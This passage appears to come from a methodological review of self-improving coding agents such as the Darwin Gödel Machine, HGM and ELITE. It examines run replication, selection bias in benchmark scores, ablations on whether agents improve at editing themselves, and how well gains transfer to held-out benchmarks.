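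### How many runs there are

Many agent benchmarks report one run per agent, without error bars, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out. With self-improving agents, researchers have to repeat the whole search, because retesting the final agent doesn't show what a second search would have found. Repeating the search is expensive, so they seldom do it.

The DGM's SWE-bench result comes from one run. Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot experiment three times, and the final scores averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On 50 tasks, the only three scores that fit those figures are 38%, 42% and 42%. If the run in their main results is one of the three, it had the lowest score.

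Ren and colleagues rightly treat a full run as the unit of replication, but with Qwen-3.7-Plus they ran the DGM and HGM only once each.

| Method and benchmark | Full runs | Final scores (%) | Mean (%) | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 50.0 | – | – |
| DGM, Polyglot | 3 | 38, 42, 42 (inferred) | 40.7 | 34.9 to 46.4 |
| DGM, SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek | 3 | 86.7, 85.0, 88.3 | 86.7 | 82.5 to 90.8 |
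| HGM, SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek | 3 | 86.7, 88.3, 90.0 | 88.3 | 84.2 to 92.5 |
| ELITE, SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek | 3 | 86.7, 85.0, 85.0 | 85.6 | 83.2 to 87.9 |
| DGM, SWE-bench Pro, Qwen | 1 | 50.0 | – | – |
| HGM, SWE-bench Pro, Qwen | 1 | 48.3 | – | – |
| ELITE, SWE-bench Pro, Qwen | 3 | 45.0, 45.0, 46.7 | 45.6 | 43.2 to 47.9 |

With only three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, instead of about 2, because three results give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. For the DGM on Polyglot, the measured standard deviation between runs was 2.3 points, but the true value could be anything from 1.2 to 14.5. Zhang and colleagues take the 2.3 points as a sign of consistent, reproducible results. The small spread is encouraging, and all three runs ended far above the starting score of 14%, but three runs are too few to rule out an occasional bad one.

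The intervals also don't cover every source of error. Each run's reported score comes from the agent that did best on the tasks used in that run's search, so all of the DGM's Polyglot scores are probably too high for the same reason that the retested one was. Averaging the three scores doesn't remove this bias.

SICA has less replication. Robeyns and colleagues report one run on their coding benchmarks and one on reasoning tasks. Their chart for the reasoning tasks shows 95% intervals around the scores, but they don't estimate how much scores would vary between runs.

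This affects comparisons between methods most, because the gaps between methods are much smaller than the gains from start to finish. On DeepSeek, the three methods' intervals overlap, and HGM leads the DGM by one task out of 60. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Verified, which gives one score per method and no spread, HGM leads by two tasks out of 60. The evidence for HGM would be strongest if its agent solved two tasks that the DGM's agent failed and the two agents got the same result on the other 58. Even that would be very weak evidence, because if two equally good agents differed on two tasks, the same agent would win both half the time. This result can't show that HGM searches better, though Wang and colleagues may be right that it does.

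### The shape of the curve

The best score so far never falls, and it can rise even when the agents aren't improving. In the earlier example, where every agent's true solve rate is 20%, the best score so far would average about 26% after 5 agents, 28% after 10, 30% after 20 and 31% after 40. This pattern looks just like a search that makes quick progress and then stalls.

A rule that keeps any edit with a higher measured score has a similar problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of an edit that lowers the true score by 5 points when the measurement noise is also 5 points. The edit will pass about 16% of the time, and when it does, it will look like a gain of about 2.6 points on average. Later edits then build on a worse agent while the measured scores show progress.

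The average score of all the new agents is a better guide, because it doesn't depend on which agent scored highest. Zhang and colleagues plot it for the agents that can still edit code, alongside the best score so far and the final agent's line of descent. Robeyns and colleagues publish the score of every SICA agent, which is better still.

Even a full record of one run contains less information than its length suggests. The DGM's 80 iterations are not independent experiments, because each new agent inherits nearly all its code from its parent. Many of the later agents descend from agent 24 and benefit from the same editing tool. If that tool had first appeared at iteration 60, the curve would have been low for most of the run and steep near the end, and readers might have mistaken this for acceleration. The agents' scores are also correlated because they share benchmark tasks, and tasks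 that suit one agent tend to suit its relatives.

SICA's 16 SWE-bench scores show how hard it is to identify a growth pattern from one run. The table gives the least-squares fit of three simple curves to those scores, with the typical error measured as the root-mean-square distance between the curve and the scores.

| Curve | Typical error | Projected score at iteration 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7.2 points | 83% |
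| Exponential growth | 7.6 points | 127% |
| Saturation (gains shrink towards a ceiling) | 6.9 points | 53% |

All three curves fit the 15 iterations about equally well. Their errors differ by less than a point, while the average standard error of the scores is about 6.5 points. The saturating curve fits slightly better, but it has an extra adjustable parameter, which always helps the fit. The projections for the next 15 iterations are completely different, and the exponential one is impossible because no agent can solve 127% of the tasks. Scores on any benchmark have to flatten eventually, even if the agent's underlying ability keeps growing.

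More iterations would help distinguish the three, but only up to a point, because the curve from a single run would still depend on when its few large discoveries happened. To find the typical shape, researchers would have to average the curves from several runs and check whether the same bend appears in most of them. The DGM's three Polyglot runs could have been a start, but Zhang and colleagues report only the mean and standard deviation of the final scores.

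### Ways to reduce the noise

The simplest remedy for the selection effect is to test the winner on tasks that played no part in the search. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) does this on four benchmarks. From each, it uses 300 items to run the search and choose the final scaffold, another 150 for checks along the way, and about 300 more only to test the chosen scaffolds. It repeats each full-evaluation search three times.

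An automatically improved scaffold may score no higher on held-out tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line benchmark. They used 45 to improve a scaffold automatically, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to test it. The average test score across three base models was 63.2% both before and after. They conclude that the search had overfitted, meaning that it had adapted the scaffold to the particular tasks it used.

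That conclusion is stronger than the data support. When the same method used all 89 tasks for both search and scoring, it raised the average only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose. Choosing between versions on 10 tasks is not much better than guessing, because the standard error at that score is 15 points. With 34 test tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points. Its design is right, but it needs more tasks.

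HGM reduces a different risk, that of choosing an agent that has had only a few tests. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the DGM and SICA pick the final agent with the highest plain average score. HGM instead uses each agent's successes and failures to estimate a range of plausible true scores, and returns the agent whose low-end estimate is highest. The experiments appear to use the 1st percentile as the low end. An agent that solved 9 of 10 tasks would then rate about 53%, and one that solved 48 of 60 would rate about 66%, so HGM would return the second even though its plain average is lower (80% against 90%). This rule makes a lucky choice less likely, though the winner's score on the search tasks can still be too high.

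Comparing agents task by task gives a more precise estimate of their difference than comparing their total scores on the same tests. Suppose an old agent solves 30 of 60 tasks and a new one solves 36. If the two scores are treated as unrelated, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of 9.0 points. Now suppose the new agent solved 9 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 3 that the old one solved. Only those 12 tasks help show which agent is better, and counting them gives a standard error of 5.6 points. Pairing works because the difficulty of each task affects both agents and largely cancels out. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, it can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

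Repeated attempts at the same tasks reduce the effect of the model's randomness, which pairing does not remove. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many times each agent must be tested for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With typical variation on 500 tasks, a 10-point gain takes one test, a 2-point gain takes 9, and a 1-point gain takes 36. By the same calculation, detecting a 5-point gain on 60 tasks would take about 12 tests. Most individual edits in these runs were tested once.

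None of this helps with differences between runs. With enough runs, researchers can estimate the uncertainty from those differences by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing whole runs at random from the ones they have, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. They have to draw whole runs because drawing individual iterations would treat closely related agents as independent. Bootstrapping a whole curve would also show whether a bend in it remains when the average is taken over different runs.

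Three runs are too few for a reliable bootstrap interval. Bootstrapping the DGM's inferred Polyglot scores gives an interval of only 38% to 42%, because the average of resampled scores can't fall outside the lowest and highest original scores. The ordinary interval for three runs, about 35% to 46%, is nearly three times as wide. No experiment in the table has more than three runs.

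## Experiments on whether better coders become better self-modifiers

Later agents may score higher because they are better at editing code or because they inherit better code, and an improvement curve alone doesn't show which. To find out, researchers have to run the loop twice, once with each parent editing itself and once with the starting agent making every edit, while keeping the archive, the base model and the rule for picking parents the same. If scores rise more with self-editing for the same amount of compute, then updating the agent that makes the edits has helped. Compute has to match because an improved agent may call its base model more often, and could score higher for that reason alone.

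*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for self-improvement claims, points out that the two runs in this design soon hold different agents. By iteration 40, the updated improver may be working on a strong agent and the original improver on a weak one, so the result doesn't show which improver would do better with the same agent. A same-start comparison does, because it gives an early improver and a late one copies of the same agent. Researchers have run the two-loop experiment on the DGM and a few other systems, and same-start comparisons on two, STOP and DGM-Hyperagents.

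### The Darwin Gödel Machine with parts removed

Zhang and colleagues compared the full DGM with three reduced versions. The first kept the starting agent as the editor throughout. The second, a "greedy" version, always took the best agent as the parent. The third had no archive and kept only the latest agent that could still edit code. The starting agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot.

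| Version | Editor | Parent | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) | Children still able to edit code, SWE-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The parent | Any agent, weighted by score and children | 50.0 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
| Fixed improver | The starting agent | Any agent, weighted by score and children | 39.0 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Greedy | The parent | The best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 | – |
| No archive | The parent | The latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 | 32.5 |

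The fixed improver gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full DGM. Roughly three-fifths of the DGM's gain could therefore be achieved without improving the editor. Zhang and colleagues call self-improvement essential for sustained gains, and report that the fixed improver progressed early and then tapered off. Its final SWE-bench score of 39.0% is close to the 40.5% of agent 24, the DGM's early breakthrough, so the DGM's final lead is about as large as its gain after agent 24.

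The SWE-bench gap of 11 points is 2.2 standard errors if both agents were tested on 200 tasks. They probably were, since 39.0% is 78 tasks out of 200 and no whole number of tasks out of 60 gives that score. The Polyglot gap is five tasks out of 50, or 1.1 standard errors. Neither calculation accounts for chance differences between search runs, and Zhang and colleagues report only one score per benchmark for each reduced version.

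The full DGM's three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7%, and if their spread is typical, a fourth run would have a 95% chance of landing between 29% and 52%. The fixed improver's 28% is just below that range, and the greedy version's 30% is just inside it. The Polyglot gap is thus a little better supported than the single scores suggest, at least for those 50 tasks.

The share of children that could still edit code is more direct evidence about editing skill. It was 41 out of 80 in the full DGM and 26 out of 80 with the fixed improver, a difference of 2.4 standard errors if the children are treated as independent. A plausible reason is that overwriting whole files, as the starting agent does, probably gets riskier as agents gain features and their files grow.

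Fewer broken children might even explain the whole gap in scores. The full DGM gained 30 points from 41 working children and the fixed improver gained 19 from 26, which is 0.73 points per working child in both runs. The exact match must be partly coincidence, because gains aren't spread evenly across children. But it fits a loop in which o1 proposes every change and a better editor can only carry the changes out more reliably. This kind of improvement is limited, because even an editor that never broke anything would have produced 80 working children instead of 41.

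Zhang and colleagues estimate that the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the fixed-improver run about $10,000. Part of the difference follows from the result itself, because the full DGM had 15 more working agents to test, at about $350 each for 60 tasks. Even so, the fixed improver gained 1.9 points per $1,000, compared with 1.4 for the full DGM. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls. That is reasonable if the fixed improver had stalled, but they did not test it with the full $22,000, which would have let it run more than twice as long.

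The archive made a bigger difference than the updated editor. Without the archive, the DGM gained 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because it had to build on its latest working agent even when that agent was poor. The greedy version could always return to its best agent, and this alone recovered 16.7 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench and 16 of the 24 lost on Polyglot. The greedy version's editor could also improve throughout the run, but its final scores matched the fixed improver's to within the noise, so updating the editor didn't help a search that chose its parents too narrowly.

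*SelfSearch* (2026) later reported a much smaller effect in a system whose agents edit themselves after reading records of earlier self-improvement episodes. Keeping the initial agent as the improver throughout lowered average success on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model, though the fixed improver did slightly better in one of the GPT lineages. Removing the records lowered average success by 2.1 and 2.9 points, respectively, so the records helped about as much as updating the improver. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from zero, even on all 500 tasks.

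### Whether a score predicts good descendants

If better coders are better self-modifiers, agents with high scores should go on to have better descendants. Wang and colleagues found that this was only weakly true of the DGM and SICA, and named the problem the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. They measure an agent's promise by its clade metaproductivity, or CMP:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

The maximum is over agent a and all the descendants it will have by the end of the search. U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E is the average over the ways the rest of the search could go. An agent that solves 30% of tasks but is expected to lead to one that solves 60% has a CMP of 60%.

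Wang and colleagues prove that a search that knew every agent's true CMP could act as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work:

- Only the final agent's score counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on what came before.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Every self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known budget.

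The machine in the proof also has access to only one parent and one child at a time, and keeps one of them. Under these conditions, CMP is the expected final result of keeping an agent, so keeping the one with the higher CMP is optimal. The theorem doesn't cover how well anyone can estimate CMP in practice.

HGM estimates an agent's CMP as the pass rate across all tests run on its clade. Suppose agent A solved 20 of 60 tasks and its two children solved 30 and 36 of 60 each, for an estimate of 86 out of 180, or 48%. Agent B solved 27 of 60, but its children solved only 20 and 16, so its estimate is 35%. HGM therefore ranks A above B, whereas a search guided by agents' own scores would rank B higher. HGM also adds some randomness through Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each agent and extends the agent with the highest draw. Agents with few tests have a wide range of plausible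 values, so they can still be chosen.

The estimate averages a clade's past results, while true CMP measures the best result still to come. HGM narrows the difference by giving more tests to agents that are doing well, which pulls the clade's average towards its best members.

To compare the guides, Wang and colleagues took the finished archive from a run of each method. For each agent, they recorded the highest score among its descendants, then correlated those scores with the method's guide. The guide for the DGM and SICA was the agent's own score. For HGM it was the clade's pass rate, calculated without the agent or the entire branch containing its best descendant, so that the score being predicted would not affect the prediction. The weighted correlations give more influence to predictions based on more tests.

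| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (own score) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM (own score) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM (relatives' scores) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the best descendants' scores, and a correlation of 0.78 accounts for about three-fifths. On SWE-bench, most of HGM's advantage depends on the weighting. Without it, HGM's correlation is 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44.

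The comparison is also biased towards HGM. Its guide uses some of an agent's descendants to predict the best of the others, and their scores are likely to be similar because they share much of their code. The other guides use only the agent's own score, which is also all HGM can use for a new agent with no descendants. An agent with only one child has no descendants left once the best branch is removed, so HGM's correlation can be informative only about agents with at least two children.

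Other features of the data lower the own-score correlations. SICA picks only top agents as parents, so the agents with descendants all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation. Noise also weakens it. If real differences made up only half the variance in both the agents' scores and their best descendants' scores, even a perfect link between ability and productivity would produce a correlation of only 0.5. HGM's guide pools more tests, so noise affects it less. The agents are also not independent data points, since a parent and a grandparent often have the same best descendant. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

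The correlations are decent evidence that descendants' results are worth using once they exist, but weaker evidence that ability and productivity diverge. A fairer test would compare both guides on the same archive, using only the results available when the search chose each parent.

An agent's CMP reflects the code its descendants inherit as well as its editing skill. HGM's set-up makes editing skill especially hard to see, because the model that edited the agents was stronger than the one that took the tests. For SWE-bench, GPT-5 did the editing and GPT-5 mini took the tests. For Polyglot, a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters did the editing and one with 30 billion took the tests. Wang and colleagues did not include a fixed improver in these comparisons.

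Better guidance modestly improved the final agents. On Polyglot, all three methods started at 20.3%, and HGM reached 30.5%, the DGM 27.1% and SICA 25.4%. These scores are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, in which case HGM would have solved two more tasks than the DGM, the same lead as on SWE-bench.

### Early and late improvers from the same start

The same-start comparison is older than the DGM. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an improver, which is a program that takes another program and uses a language model to return a better one. Since an improver is itself a program, it can be its own input:

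Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model and û is the meta-utility, which measures how good the improver's solutions are on a set of ordinary tasks. STOP selects improvers by the quality of the solutions they produce, whereas the DGM selects agents by how well they solve tasks themselves. STOP still relies on an assumption much like the DGM's. Zelikman and colleagues reasoned that an improver that does well on ordinary problems is more likely to be a well-built program, and so to be good at improving itself.

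The rewritten improver was better than the original with GPT-4, but the recursion made performance worse with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The loop was the same in each case, so whether it helped depended on the model inside it. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which had models build agents for five kinds of task, also found large differences between models. Few of these agents matched ones that people had engineered, and proprietary frontier models built most of those that did.

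*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the DGM that was first published in March, contains the most ambitious same-start test. Its system, DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), keeps the DGM's archive but removes the fixed step in which a separate model decides what to change. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which solves problems, with a meta agent, which can edit the whole program, including itself. In the main experiments, people still set the scoring and the rule for picking parents.

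Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians. On Polyglot, DGM-H did about as well as the DGM, rising from 14.0% to 34.0% on the search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The ablations used two other domains, paper review and robotics. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised on making the robot walk forward and were tested on making it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives test scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% intervals.

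| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H, fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| DGM, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The gap between the updated and fixed meta agents is far larger than in the DGM, but the paper-review figures exaggerate it. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. One hyperagent's notes on its results suggest that about half the papers were acceptances, so even guessing in the right format would score around 0.5. Fixing the format could therefore account for most of the 0.71 gap. The original meta agent was also very basic, with a prompt to modify any part of the codebase but no explanation of what the changes were for.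 The robotics gap of 0.16 is more informative because the starting agent could sometimes produce a working answer.

For the same-start comparison, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze a meta agent, let it produce k new task agents from an initial one, and measure how much better the best new agent does on the test than the initial agent. They ran this comparison in a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robotics, choosing the one whose descendants had improved most over it and giving less weight to distant descendants. This selection could favour a lucky agent, but testing in a new domain largely removes that bias.

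With k set at 50, the original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0, and the transferred hyperagents gained 0.630. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then transferred the meta agents and task agents separately. When paired with the original task agent, the evolved meta agents gained between 0.55 and 0.66 in five runs, while the original meta agent gained between 0.0 and 0.13. If the two were equally good, all five runs of one would beat all five runs of the other by chance less than 1% of the time. Transferring only the evolved task agents brought a median gain of 0.10. Editors from the customised DGM gained nothing in this domain.

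This is the best evidence so far that a self-modifying system can become better at improving agents, and that this ability can carry over to a new kind of task. The size of the effect is harder to judge. The original task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so part of each large gain came from fixing one defect that the original meta agent usually failed to fix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also did not match the amount of computation, and an evolved meta agent could make more model calls per iteration.

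A longer experiment suggests that the advantage doesn't last. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 on mathematics grading and a fresh hyperagent reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The fresh hyperagent had evidently learned most of what it needed during the run. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that gains get harder at higher scores, which could make a real advantage look smaller. But a grader designed by people scored 0.670 on the same test, so both could still have improved.

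The useful changes to the meta agents included a tracker for scores across generations and a memory for conclusions about what had worked. In one note, an agent recorded that generation 55 was accurate but rejected too many papers, and proposed combining its strictness with the better balance of generation 64. Keeping such records is clearly useful, as the *SelfSearch* result also suggests, but an agent can start keeping them only once. In a further experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for picking parents. Their rules led to an average score of 0.491 over the two domains, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

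### How strong the link is

Better agents probably become better self-modifiers, but the benefit seems to be larger when the first improver is worse. The benefit was largest in DGM-H, whose first meta agent had almost no instructions, and moderate in the DGM, whose first editor had to overwrite whole files. An unimproved editor can also achieve a lot with a good enough model. In ELITE, the bare starting agent made the edits that produced more than four-fifths of the total gain.

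Compounding can continue only if the improver gets better repeatedly. The experiments mostly compare the first improver with later ones, so they don't show whether it improved steadily or benefited from one early repair. Another DGM ablation could help by fixing the editor at agent 24 instead of the starting agent. If that run also reached 50%, the better editing tool would account for the whole benefit, and later changes to the editor would have added nothing. If it fell well short, the editor must have kept improving after agent 24.

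The DGM's results allow a crude estimate of the feedback, using Yudkowsky's ratio k, the further gain that each point of gain produces. If the fixed improver's gain is the direct part of the full DGM's gain and the rest is feedback, k is 11/30, or 0.37, on SWE-bench and 10/24, or 0.42, on Polyglot. At 0.37, feedback raises the total to about 1.6 times the direct gain and then dies away. With sampling error alone, k on SWE-bench could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.7. The full DGM's extra spending probably makes these estimates too high, but they may be too low because the runs were limited in length.

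One would expect mixed results like these if compounding is real but weak. The DGM and DGM-H probably compound by the weaker definition, which compares improved agents only with the original, although neither experiment matched costs. Sunehag's stricter definition compares each agent with the agent that produced it, and no experiment has shown agents meeting it for several generations in a row.

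## Whether the gains carry over to other benchmarks

A forecaster can't use an agent's score on the tasks that guided the search to tell whether it has become better at programming, because the search favours any change that raises that score. Some of these changes, such as a tool that edits part of a file, help with almost any programming problem. Others help only with the projects, languages or test formats in that set, and a gain that disappears on other tasks isn't growth in the agent's capability.

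Transfer also matters for compounding, because the agent improves by editing its own source code, which isn't part of any of these benchmarks. A change that helps only with Django tasks won't make the agent better at rewriting itself.

### From SWE-bench to Polyglot and back

Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from each DGM run and tested it on the other benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot's 225 tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent from the Polyglot run solved 30.7%, or four more tasks. The SWE-bench run therefore achieved nearly nine-tenths of the Polyglot run's gain without using any Polyglot tasks. The SWE-bench agent's 14.7-point improvement is almost four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be noise.

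Much less carried over from Polyglot to SWE-bench. The agent from the Polyglot run solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%, while the agent from the SWE-bench run reached 50.0%. A gain of 4.5 points on 200 tasks is about one standard error, so the true gain could easily be zero.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the DGM's improvements reflect "general skill acquisition rather than overfitting". The first result supports this well, but the second hardly does. The difference is odd because the two agents have much the same features. Perhaps a search on Polyglot rarely rewards an agent for navigating a large repository, since most Polyglot solutions fit in one file. The base model may also explain the difference, since the starting scores suggest it changed along with the benchmark. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Polyglot agent gained only 1.3 points even on Polyglot.

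Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the DGM on Polyglot's Python tasks alone. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the run on all languages, and somewhat worse on the other languages. It still far outperformed the starting agent and Aider on languages that were not part of the search. This is an easier test than a new benchmark because the format stays the same. Some exercises also recur across languages. For example, the 50-task subset includes one called "wordy" in Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust.

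### The comparison on SWE-bench Pro

Ren and colleagues also tested the agents from their DGM, HGM and ELITE runs on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks (25 from Django and 25 from Sphinx) and 50 Polyglot tasks. These tests measured whether gains carried over from the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, whose scores had guided the DGM and HGM but not ELITE. The table gives the starting scores in percent and each system's gain in percentage points.

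| Base model | Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Starting score | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| | DGM | +26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| | HGM | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| | ELITE | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | Starting score | 33.3 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| | DGM | +16.7 | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| | HGM | +15.0 | +6.0 | +8.0 |
| | ELITE | +12.3 | +8.7 | +11.3 |

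With DeepSeek, the DGM and HGM improved greatly on the tasks that guided them and hardly at all on the others. With Qwen, the gap was smaller, though the DGM and HGM had only one run each. HGM kept about half of its gain when tested on Polyglot and two-fifths when tested on Verified, and it finished within one or two tasks of ELITE on both. The DGM gained three tasks on Verified and none on Polyglot.

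In a separate experiment that started from Polyglot, Liu and colleagues also found that HGM's gains barely carried over. They tested the agents that HGM and MGM had produced there, unchanged, on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in several programming languages. HGM's agent fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on Pro and rose from 41.7% to 43.3% on Multilingual. MGM's agent rose to 26.7% on Pro and 55.0% on Multilingual.

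These scores are consistent with 60 tasks per benchmark. If so, HGM's agent solved one fewer task than the starting agent across the two benchmarks, and MGM's solved 14 more, a gain of about two standard errors. MGM's gain here was roughly a quarter to a third of its 42.4-point gain on Polyglot. Liu and colleagues attribute this transfer to MGM's comparisons across tasks and branches, which is plausible, but they tested only one agent from each method. MGM also selects agents by score, so selection by score doesn't prevent transfer.

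### Overfitting and its rivals

Ren and colleagues suggest that repeatedly selecting agents on a fixed set of tasks encourages changes that help only on those tasks. This can happen even if no agent contains a hard-coded answer.

However, their own results show that overfitting can't be the whole explanation. ELITE had no scores to overfit to, yet it still gained far more on Pro than elsewhere, evidently because the Pro tasks left more room for a better scaffold to help. If the DGM's gain had carried over at ELITE's rate, it would have been about 10 points on Verified and 6 on Polyglot. Overfitting therefore has to explain a shortfall of roughly 10 points on Verified and 7 on Polyglot, not the full 27.

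Variants of ELITE make even that shortfall doubtful. All of these used DeepSeek, and each variant had one run.

| How the next agent was chosen | Task scores used? | Pro (%) | Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Full ELITE: combine compatible changes | No | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| Make one change and keep it if it runs | No | 81.7 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
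| Model picks one of seven children | No | 83.3 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Model compares children in pairs | No | 85.0 | 72.0 | 46.0 |
| Highest score on 30 Pro tasks | Yes | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |

The variant that made one change at a time gained 21.7 points on Pro and nothing on the other two benchmarks, almost exactly the DGM's pattern, even though it was given no scores. The variant that compared children in pairs, also without scores, lost 18 points on Polyglot. Transfer results differed by at most one task between choosing the child with the highest score and letting the model pick. ELITE's better transfer may therefore come from combining several changes rather than from ignoring scores, but one run per variant is too few to establish either explanation.

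Another possible explanation is that a stronger starting agent has fewer serious general faults left to fix. In the original DGM runs, the bare agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.2% on Polyglot. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an agent with the same basic tools scored 64.0% on subsets of both. A newer model can work around clumsy tools, so it gains less from better ones. The Qwen agent started lower and showed more transfer, which fits this explanation. But the DeepSeek agent still had room to improve, since ELITE gained 9.3 points on Verified from the same start. With Claude Opus 5.5 and mini-swe-agent, ELITE gained 8.0 points on Verified and 6.0 on Polyglot from starting scores of 70.0% and 72.0%.

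Wang, Zhu and colleagues give a similar reason for the lack of improvement on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. A shell tool and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve there, so the remaining failures may be due to the model. They then tried ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. With Claude Opus 4.8, agents with a fixed scaffold scored 43.3 on average, while agents that had the same budget of actions but could rewrite their memory, skills and tools during play scored 77.5. The latter adapted to one game at a time, and the researchers weren't looking for a scaffold that would transfer. Such narrow adaptation can be useful, but a forecaster shouldn't count it as growth in general ability.

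The small transfer sets add more uncertainty. On 50 tasks, each is worth 2 points, and the starting agent's score of 64.0% has a standard error of 6.8 points. If that score was high by chance, all three systems improved more than the table shows. But the ranking of the systems doesn't depend on the starting score. All three DeepSeek runs of ELITE beat all six runs of the DGM and HGM on both transfer sets. If the methods were equally good, this would happen on a given set about 1 time in 84. ELITE's lead on these tasks is therefore probably real, but it may not hold for other tasks, especially as the Verified ones come from only two projects.

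Ren and colleagues developed ELITE, so they also had an interest in the outcome, but there is little sign that they set up the rival systems badly. Five of the eight authors had worked on HGM, and both rivals slightly outscored ELITE on Pro. However, judging by the reported speed and duration, the DGM made only about 25 self-modifications per run, compared with 80 in its original experiment. A longer search might have found more generally useful changes, or it might have fitted the 60 tasks more closely.

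### New tasks from the same benchmark

The cleanest test for overfitting keeps the benchmark and changes only the tasks. Ren and colleagues didn't test their agents on other SWE-bench Pro tasks, so their results can't show whether the agents were fitted to the 60 tasks or to Pro as a whole. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *HarnessCompass*, using SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.4 as the base model. They improved a scaffold on 50 randomly drawn tasks and kept the other 450 for testing.

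An earlier method called AHE gained 9.0 points on the 50 search tasks but only 3.1 on the 450 new ones, less than one standard error. HarnessCompass gained 12.0 points on the search tasks and 8.8 on the new ones. It rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or private function, and any code triggered by words found only in certain tasks. Its editor must also assess whether a change would still help with an unfamiliar library.

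Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. The rule against task-specific edits raised scores by 8.0 points on the search tasks and 6.8 on new tasks. When they also gave the editor the coding agent's reports on where the scaffold had hindered it, the gain rose to 12.0 points on the search tasks but fell to 4.2 on new tasks. This pattern suggests overfitting, although the fall of 2.6 points is within the noise. The last part, which develops code and written guidance separately and then merges the useful edits, raised the gain on new tasks to 8.8 points.

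The DGM's retest on the full Polyglot benchmark gave a similar result, with about three-fifths of the gain carrying over to tasks outside the search set. *DarwinX* (2026) reports a favourable result from a very small test. Its system improved a scaffold using 94 tasks, and the improved scaffold solved three more of 41 held-out tasks with each of two base models. That is a gain of 7 points, which is less than one standard error on a set that small.

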